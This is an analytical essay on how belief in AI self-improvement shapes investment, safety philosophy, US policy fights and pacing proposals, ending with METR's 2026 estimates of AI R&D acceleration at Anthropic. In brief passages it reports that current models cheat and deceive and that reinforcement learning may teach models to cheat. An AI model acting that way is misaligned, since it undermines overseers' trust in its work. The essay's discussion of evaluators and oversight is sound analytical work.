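Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the focus was on revenue. He thought the danger, if anything, helped AI companies, because if AI can break into any computer system, businesses and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves, whatever else they cut. This argument requires AI that is dangerous enough to frighten customers but controllable enough to protect them.

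Even an investor who believes the catastrophists can rationally ignore the risk of extinction. Peck writes that existential risk is "hard to hedge". Suppose Anthropic's shares and an ordinary index fund would each be worth $100 in ten years if humanity survives. A 10 per cent chance of extinction lowers the expected value of both to $90, so it gives the investor no reason to prefer the fund. Selling the shares wouldn't protect the investor from extinction, and one small shareholder has almost no effect on whether it happens.

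Share prices are therefore nearly useless as a measure of how seriously investors take extinction. They should respond much more to smaller disasters that investors would survive but lose money on. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer of the brokerage Siebert, worries less about the end of humanity than about something like the faulty software update that wiped out much of the market value of the security company CrowdStrike. Other investors fear that talk of doom will lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute theirs. Nolan quotes a related warning from the prospectus that a catastrophic AI accident might be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole insurance industry, to cover.

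Shareholders can lose only what they invested, however many other people an AI accident harms, but they keep their share of the profits if all goes well. They can therefore gain from a gamble that is bad for humanity as a whole, even if they agree with the catastrophists about the odds.

### Bets on self-improvement

Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund based on his forecast of an intelligence explosion. He founded it in 2024, the year he published *Situational Awareness*, and gave it the same name. The fund's early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and Daniel Gross, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Its director of research was Carl Shulman, co-author of the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper on reducing the risk of an intelligence explosion.

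The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of that year, when the American stock market returned about 6 per cent. The fund bought shares in companies that would benefit from AI, such as chipmakers and power suppliers, and held a stake in Anthropic. It also placed smaller bets against industries that might lose out because of AI.

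These returns are good evidence that Aschenbrenner saw the demand for chips and electricity earlier than most investors, but much weaker evidence that he is right about takeoff. A power company's shares rise if laboratories build more data centres, and laboratories may build them because chatbots are popular. Half a year is also a short time to judge a fund, particularly one that holds many shares likely to rise and fall together.

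Other investors have backed companies that aim to automate AI research. The Information reported in 2026 that Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million to develop a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", and that Inherent, which is also pursuing recursive self-improvement, had raised $50 million. Ricursive, a separate company, had raised $300 million for AI tools that help design AI chips.

| Company | Sum raised | Aim |
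|---|---|---|
| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million | A system equal to 50,000 researchers |
| Ricursive | $300 million | AI tools for chip design |
| Inherent | $50 million | Recursive self-improvement |

Ricursive needs the premise least, because chip designers already pay for better tools and would keep doing so if AI progress slowed. Recursive Superintelligence is closer to a pure bet on the premise, because its plan depends on AI becoming a very capable researcher. But its investors don't have to expect an intelligence explosion. They could make money if a larger company bought the start-up for its staff, or if later investors were more excited.

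The three companies raised $1 billion between them, about an eightieth of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. Investors will put large sums into plans for self-improvement, but they put far more into a company with customers.

### Could revenue explain it all?

Anthropic's sales have grown fast enough to attract investors who have never heard of an intelligence explosion. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese account of the prospectus, gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Computing costs fell over the same period from more than ten times revenue to 48 per cent of it. Net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, which means that existing customers were together spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

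Growth like this can justify a very high price without superintelligence. Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, Bloomberg reported. Revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year, so the price was roughly 21 times annual sales. If sales doubled twice more, the same price would be about five times annual sales, which is not unusual for a profitable software company. An investor who expected that growth and healthy profit margins could accept the $965 billion valuation even if AI never did more than program very well.

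Revenue explains the earlier investments much less well. In 2023, Anthropic sought up to $5 billion, about 120 times its revenue that year. Its backers must have been relying on a forecast, but it could have been simply that AI would sell well, since ChatGPT had become a huge success a few months before.

Some backers also had ordinary commercial reasons to invest, which did not depend on believing that AI would soon improve itself. In the autumn of 2023, Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion and Google promised up to $2 billion. Both rent computers to AI companies, so some of the money would come back to them as fees, and each gained a customer for its own chips.

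If investors mainly care about sales, a disappointing quarter should lower the company's value. Investors who mainly expect a takeoff should care more about who is closest to automating AI research. Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4 per cent when its growth slowed in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that people had already seen much of the bad news coming. This is only weak evidence that investors mainly care about sales, because someone who expects a takeoff also wants the company to have money for chips.

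The two explanations are also connected. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, some of the revenue that reassures sceptical investors comes from that self-improvement. These investors can profit from it without expecting it to accelerate out of control.

Revenue explains the investment of 2026 better than belief in takeoff does, since it would justify much of that investment even if nobody held the belief. The belief probably mattered most before there was revenue, when it persuaded a few people to found and fund the laboratories. It still attracts money to start-ups that have little else to offer.

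### The donors

People worried about AI have given away much smaller sums. The largest long-standing donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose fortune came mainly from Facebook. In his 2023 overview of the field, Stephen McAleese estimated that the organization had spent about $336 million on AI safety in total, and he later estimated its 2023 spending at about $46 million.

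Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, reported that his donations paid for $44 million of grants in 2023, though not all of them were for AI safety. He had promised to give at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, at its lowest price that year, which was about $24 million. In 2023, the field's two best-known funders depended more on money from Facebook and cryptocurrency than on money from the laboratories.

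Such funding had already proved fragile once. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a supporter of effective altruism, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. Its small team included Aschenbrenner, and by the end of June it had committed $132 million to AI safety and other causes. FTX collapsed in November, the team resigned, and many organisations lost grants they had been counting on. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

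The Future Fund left unusually direct evidence that its beliefs about AI influenced its spending. In September 2022 it published its estimates, including a 20 per cent chance of human-level general AI by 2043. It offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change those estimates enough, because a different forecast would lead it to spend differently. The fund collapsed before it could award any.

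FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, and the investment outperformed almost everything else FTX owned. FTX's administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers and other creditors, and safety charities got none of the money.

### Giving that depends on the laboratories

The next wave of giving could be much larger, and most of it would come from shares in AI laboratories. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that employees had promised shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Rijo reports that the matching programme cost Anthropic $2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, enough to turn an operating profit into a loss. This was an accounting charge rather than cash paid to charities, but it was more than 20 times the combined total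 of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety and Tallinn's giving to all causes in 2023.

The founders' pledges could be even larger. If the seven founders together owned 5 per cent of a company worth $965 billion, four-fifths of their shares would be worth about $39 billion. The pledges don't commit the money to AI safety, so much of it may go to global health or other causes. But even a tenth of the $39 billion would be more than 40 times what the two older donors gave in 2023.

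OpenAI's non-profit foundation is in a similar position. After the company reorganised in October 2025, the foundation owned about 26 per cent of it, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation promised an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Moskovitz also has some exposure as an early investor in Anthropic, though he reportedly moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle in 2025 to reduce the conflict of interest.

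It is hard to work out what share of today's safety grants comes from stock in AI laboratories, because donors may sell shares years before making a grant and employees can give privately. The older donors show that the field didn't depend on such stock in the past, but the pledges mean it soon could.

That would give safety organisations an awkward interest in the success of the companies they watch. A treaty that stopped the development of frontier AI might achieve what some of them want but also destroy much of their funding. This could influence a charity's staff even if no donor threatened to withdraw a grant, because they can see where its money comes from. Tallinn, who called for limits on AI training despite his stake in Anthropic, is a partial counterexample. But he was already rich, and an organisation that depends on one donor for its salaries has less freedom.

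Selling the shares would reduce the conflict, and Anthropic's listing makes this easier once any restrictions on early sales expire. A sale would also protect charities from losing money at the worst time, because a serious accident involving Claude would make safety research more urgent and would probably cut the value of the shares meant to pay for it.

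## How the belief shaped policy coalitions

Laboratory heads and the people who fear their work have readily signed the same warnings but have found it hard to support the same laws. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known warning, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The signatories included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who ran the three leading laboratories, as well as Hinton, Bengio and the donors Tallinn and Moskovitz.

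The sentence doesn't mention self-improvement or superintelligence, or call for any particular action. People who wanted to build AI carefully could therefore sign it alongside people who wanted nobody to build it. *The Problem* (2024), a statement of the views of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, quotes the sentence to support its position that smarter-than-human AI would be "an unprecedented catastrophe" if it arrived this decade. Altman signed the same sentence and kept trying to build such AI. None of the three laboratory heads had signed the open letter of two months earlier, which called for a six-month pause.

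A year later 25 academics, including Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman but nobody who ran a laboratory, went further. According to the University of Oxford (2024), they asked governments to set up expert institutions that could act fast, and to pass rules that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability and relax if progress slowed. People who disagree about takeoff can support such a rule because it requires little of companies if the sceptics are right.

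### What the September paper asks for

The laboratories' own scientists joined such a request in the paper of 28 September 2026 on the intelligence explosion. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that the paper has more than 20 authors and traces it to the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Hinton and Bengio wrote it with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor and vice president at Meta. They all wrote in a personal capacity, so their recommendations don't bind their employers.

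Unlike the 2023 sentence, the paper states the premise outright and cites figures on how much research AI already does. It also includes specific requests to governments, which GovAI sorts into three groups.

The first group of measures would give governments information about AI research. Governments should place auditors inside frontier companies and make the companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and whether AI takes part in important research decisions. The second group would let governments steer or stop AI development. It includes safety requirements for continued development, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, a way to shut down dangerous experiments, and rules that AI research take place on networks cut off from the outside world. Governments should also prepare international agreements to slow progress and tools to check that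 other countries comply. The third group would prepare for AI's effects, with measures ranging from emergency plans for cyberattacks and job losses to ways for citizens to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that the authors call an explosion far from certain. They argue for acting now because governments may have no time to act later. This is an argument for insurance, and it supports the first group of measures much more strongly than the second. Reporting costs a company little, and a sceptic should welcome it because the reports might show that progress isn't accelerating. A speed limit would cost a lot and bring no safety benefit if the danger is imaginary.

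The wording also leaves open the hardest question, which is when a slowdown will be needed. Hinton and Pachocki can both sign a call for agreements to slow down "if needed" without agreeing on the answer.

### Chips for China

American controls on chip exports are the clearest case of one policy serving opposite aims. In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or much of the equipment for making them, without a licence. Officials cited military uses, such as designing nuclear weapons. A few weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. People can want such a lead without believing in self-improving AI, and many members of Congress support the controls simply because they worry about China's army.

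Export controls on chips look far more important if chips will soon run millions of AI researchers, because a country with more chips will then have more researchers. People who want to win the AI race want that lead, and cautious people may want it too, because it would allow time for safety work. Amodei made both arguments in his January 2026 essay. According to Semafor's summary, he argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, and that export controls would help with both.

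A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American military, compares seven AI strategies, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. Under "dominance", the United States leads the development of AI and suppresses everyone else's. Under "deterrence", it halts its own frontier development and uses all its national power to stop foreign programmes. Both strategies require a way to hold rivals back, so their supporters could vote for the same export controls even though they disagree about whether the United States should halt its own development too.

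Controls on China don't slow American laboratories and may even speed them up, because when chips are scarce, those that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to American buyers. Anyone who wants the whole world to slow down therefore needs limits in the United States too, and eventually needs China to agree to them. Someone seeking such a treaty might relax the controls in exchange for inspections, which someone who wants to win has no reason to do.

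In his November essay, Amodei calls for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and in September he wrote that the United States could pace AI development without losing its lead. That is a lot to ask of China, which would be agreeing to slow down while behind. Its leaders might still agree if they feared losing control of AI more than they resented being second.

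The strongest opposition to the export controls comes from boosters. Huang has called them a failure that lost Nvidia its Chinese customers and encouraged China to make its own chips. David Sacks has argued that the United States wins if the whole world builds on American technology. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds.

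Huang's position makes sense if AI is like other technologies, where market share matters for decades and no single year settles the outcome, but it makes little sense to someone who expects the race to end by 2030. Among people who think mainly about AI, support for the controls therefore depends less on hope or fear than on whether they expect a short lead to be decisive.

### California and the fight over state laws

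In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage in certain kinds of disaster.

Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI said that such rules should come from Congress. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

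Altman had signed the extinction statement 15 months before OpenAI opposed the bill. The two acts are consistent if he really preferred a national law, but Congress was not close to passing a comparable one. Knowing who agreed about the danger did little to help legislators predict who would accept legal liability for it.

Wiener tried again with a milder bill, SB 53, which dropped the shutdown requirement and the liability for disasters. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who speak out. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

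By May 2025 the argument had moved to whether states should regulate AI at all. Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws, and that month the House of Representatives voted to block most state regulation of AI for ten years. Supporters said companies couldn't comply with 50 different sets of rules and still beat China.

The premise mattered here because it affected how serious a decade without state laws seemed. To someone who expects ordinary progress, that is a long delay, but someone who expects an explosion thinks it covers the whole period in which laws could make a difference. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off." A year later, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say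 hello.

The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1, a majority that the catastrophists could never have assembled without allies who had concerns other than superintelligence. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the final effort against the measure, was defending laws that protect children online and stop companies from copying musicians' voices. State officials of both parties wanted to keep their powers. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had backed SB 1047 the year before, when its members were already worried about AI replacing them.

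Coalition members are also easy to win over separately. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a plan to override them with a national law. The order said this plan should leave state protections for children alone. A senator who cares mainly about children could accept that bargain, but a catastrophist would gain nothing from it, because age checks on chatbots don't affect how fast a laboratory trains its next model.

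### Money for elections

Both sides then raised money to influence the 2026 congressional elections, including through super PACs. These American political committees can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The table lists the largest early commitments.

| Group | Main known backers | Early money | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | $125 million raised in 2025 | One light national standard in place of state laws |
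| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million planned by February 2026 | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First | Anthropic, with $20 million | At least $50 million sought | Safety rules, and no pre-emption without a strong national law |

Leading the Future, which fights state safety laws, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores is a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law similar to California's. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave money to the group personally, not on behalf of the company. In 2018 he had warned Musk that winning the race wouldn't matter if everyone died. Anthropic funds a group that defends state safety laws, even though its chief executive and OpenAI's both signed the 2023 statement.

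These sums also make it harder to infer public opinion from election results. Candidates who received the money may have talked about jobs, electricity bills or China, so a win doesn't necessarily mean that voters had a view on AI self-improvement.

### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as they had in 2023, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not.

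The other signatories, who made the news, included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, also signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

The signatures don't show how many signatories expect an intelligence explosion. The statement's introduction lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and extinction among its reasons for concern, so a trade unionist could sign because of jobs and a general because of national security. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is 50 years away can sign without giving anything up, since the ban wouldn't affect anything that exists.

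That broadens the coalition but hides a disagreement that any real ban would expose. To prohibit superintelligence before it exists, a government would have to restrict the research that might lead to it, much of which also improves translation software and medical tools. A signatory who expects a fast takeoff would want the limit set well short of the danger, close to today's models, while one who expects a slow takeoff could let companies go much further.

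### From a call to slow down to a quarrel about measurement

In January 2026 Amodei still distanced himself from the catastrophists. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his complaint that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 often used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", though he thought the real danger was now closer. By September he wanted the industry to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he explained why he had not wanted this earlier. A pause in 2023 would have made little sense, he wrote, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat and deceive in ways that researchers can learn from, so an extra year or two would be useful. He was careful to add that pacing does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps:

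1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

The essay appeared on 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). Musk posted "Dario is right." Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026). OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards.

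Trump telephoned Huang two days after the essay. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), Trump described the effort to slow AI as either politically motivated or a Chinese scheme. Zhou's *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (2026) reports that Huang thanked him for "seeing through the trick". But Huang's own complaint was more moderate. He said that the panic forced people into a false choice between fast innovation and safety.

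On 29 September, a day after the paper on the intelligence explosion appeared, Trump brought the two sides together at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce it. Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Amodei called the accord "a start".

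Trump had not accepted the premise, although the title suggests he had. On the same day, he ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, so the new term covers even spam filters. Huang could sign the accord beside Amodei because it uses the catastrophists' word for products that Nvidia's customers already sell.

Amodei asked for more in November, when he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The September paper contains versions of most of them. By November he had given the evaluators access, but the speed limits still depended on his rivals or Congress.

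Altman and Brockman responded on 30 November by proposing a different kind of limit. Under their proposal, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested using perplexity to measure the limits, which was Pachocki's idea.

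Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 half the time and 1/8 the other half. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. The measure takes little compute and works on almost any language model, which matters if competitors are to check one another.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan was lead author on a 2020 study showing that text prediction, which perplexity measures, improves steadily as companies add chips and data.

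Good evidence supports his first objection. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than people did, though those models could do hardly any useful work. A limit set at human performance on this task would have been exceeded before ChatGPT existed. A useful limit would therefore have to be set at a different level, and nobody knows which level corresponds to danger.

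The objection about gaming is at least as serious. A company would gain by making its model look worse, whereas on most tests it cheats by making the model look better. It might train a model to predict text badly while keeping its skill at programming. Even an honest company would have an incentive to work on what the measure doesn't cover. Kaplan expects that to be reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Christiano and others fear that models learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, so the wrong limit could slow safer progress and speed up the more dangerous kind.

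By December, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that there should be limits but disagreed about which units to use. That is progress for anyone who wants a slower pace, but it falls well short of a rule that would make either company delay a model.

### Do the warnings keep competitors out?

Andreessen describes such alliances with the economist Bruce Yandle's term "Baptists and bootleggers." Yandle pointed out in 1983 that American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays were supported both by Baptists, who wanted people to drink less, and by bootleggers, who could sell more when legal shops were closed. Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI regulation has its own Baptists, who sincerely fear the technology, and bootleggers, who run large AI companies and want rules that new competitors can't afford to follow.

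The fear is plausible because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs any company $5 million a year. That is about 0.01 per cent of revenue for Anthropic, which had sales of about $46 billion a year in mid-2026, but 10 per cent for a start-up with sales of $50 million. Legislators can remove most of the large companies' advantage by exempting small ones, as California did from its heaviest duties. A company only just large enough to face those duties would spend 1 per cent of its revenue on compliance.

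The laboratories' record also counts against the charge that they frightened the public in order to get regulation, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Many of the warnings come from people with no product to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and the academics who wrote the 2024 recommendations would have gained little from keeping start-ups out of the market.

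The narrower charge that Anthropic wants rules that suit it is harder to dismiss. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit his company because they would make rivals adopt tests and audits it already carries out. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement". Siegler thinks a slowdown might serve the leading laboratories in general, and says this explanation can't be completely discounted.

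Whether a limit on AI would serve the leading companies depends on the kind of limit. Audit requirements favour companies that already conduct audits. A cap on the most capable models hurts the leader, which has to wait while others catch up, unless the cap slows them too. The leading companies could also profit by agreeing to train new models more slowly. Each could then spend less on chips without falling behind the others, but customers would have to accept slower improvement. Competition law is meant to prevent such agreements, and Amodei wants narrow exemptions for discussions about safety. A government could reduce the danger of collusion by setting the pace itself.

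The evidence for capture is strongest on who checks the laboratories. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and backs the requirement with large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, arguing that if they earned a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, many would soon apply for jobs at the company they were checking. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before it collapsed.

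Zhou adds a case from the week after Amodei's essay, when Anthropic announced on 18 September that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI. Independent evaluators have a milder conflict of interest, since some of their funding comes from donors who have invested in AI companies. These conflicts don't show that the evaluators' findings are wrong, but a law that relied on evaluators would need to give them secure public money and the power to publish.

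Huang has made the charge most bluntly. Two days before Amodei's essay came out, he suggested at a Goldman Sachs conference that the alarm about AI and cybersecurity was a way of selling security products: "What better way to create demand than by manufacturing a problem?" Zhou points out that Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, $89 billion of it from data centres. A slowdown would threaten those sales, so Huang has at least as strong an interest in dismissing the danger as Amodei has in describing it.

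Motives on both sides therefore cancel out as evidence about the danger. They would be more informative if someone made a real sacrifice by acting against them, but the examples so far are small. Amodei went ahead with Anthropic's share sale. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

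## What the measurements of 2026 show about self-improvement

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published the most detailed measurements of self-improvement on 5 November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, most of METR's team concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR guessed that AI was the main reason.

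### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. It held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but did not try those models.

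*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the assessment as "commissioned" by Anthropic, which was about to sell shares. But METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. METR had also criticised Anthropic earlier, in May, when it found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence for the company's claim that the risk from automated research was very low, even though METR agreed with the claim (METR, 2026).

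METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
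| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 95 per cent interval makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger than it was.

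METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the speed-up may not be real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The unreleased models are the most valuable part of the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models' scores alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The newer, unreleased models' scores continue the steeper trend, which makes a lasting acceleration more plausible.

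### How much of it is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said the biggest was probably hiring. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

AI still contributes mostly by helping people. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more with AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

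Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said such details could show other laboratories how to go faster. The concern is reasonable, but without this evidence outsiders can't check the figure of 80 per cent or the finding, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These two conclusions matter most for predicting an intelligence explosion, and outsiders have to trust METR on both.

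A second METR report, published the same day, shows how much the public can miss. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement. The private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

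### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic's own figures sound far more dramatic than a doubling. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company accepted into its software. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* adds two test results. Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a test of how much a model can speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

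None of these figures measures how fast AI itself is improving. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and coding is only part of a researcher's job. If coding used to take 60 per cent of the working week and is now eight times as fast, a week's work takes 47.5 per cent as long, so the researcher gets through about 2.1 times as much.

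Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a similar result with standard economic models. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though some colleagues disagree. He assumed that today's code is as good and as concise as the code people used to write. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, the gain is smaller.

GovAI cites a rise from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August in the share of research and development work that Claude does with only high-level supervision. This measure bears more directly on self-improvement, but it counts tasks without weighing their importance. A model could do a quarter of all tasks while people still made every decision about what to research next.

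Staff estimates are the weakest evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But METR (2026) warns that participants in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points.

The models in that study slowed experienced programmers down. This result is now out of date, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on how AI speeds programmers up. The follow-up study could give only a probable lower limit on the speedup, because it systematically missed the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most (METR, 2026). The old study is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

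Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, thinks that doubled progress nevertheless requires researchers to have become roughly ten times as fast. Her estimate has four steps:

1. Better models come from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
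2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to hold the new pace.
4. After several months of this, the figure is perhaps 10.

The result is close to the staff's figure of 12, but only weakly confirms it. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

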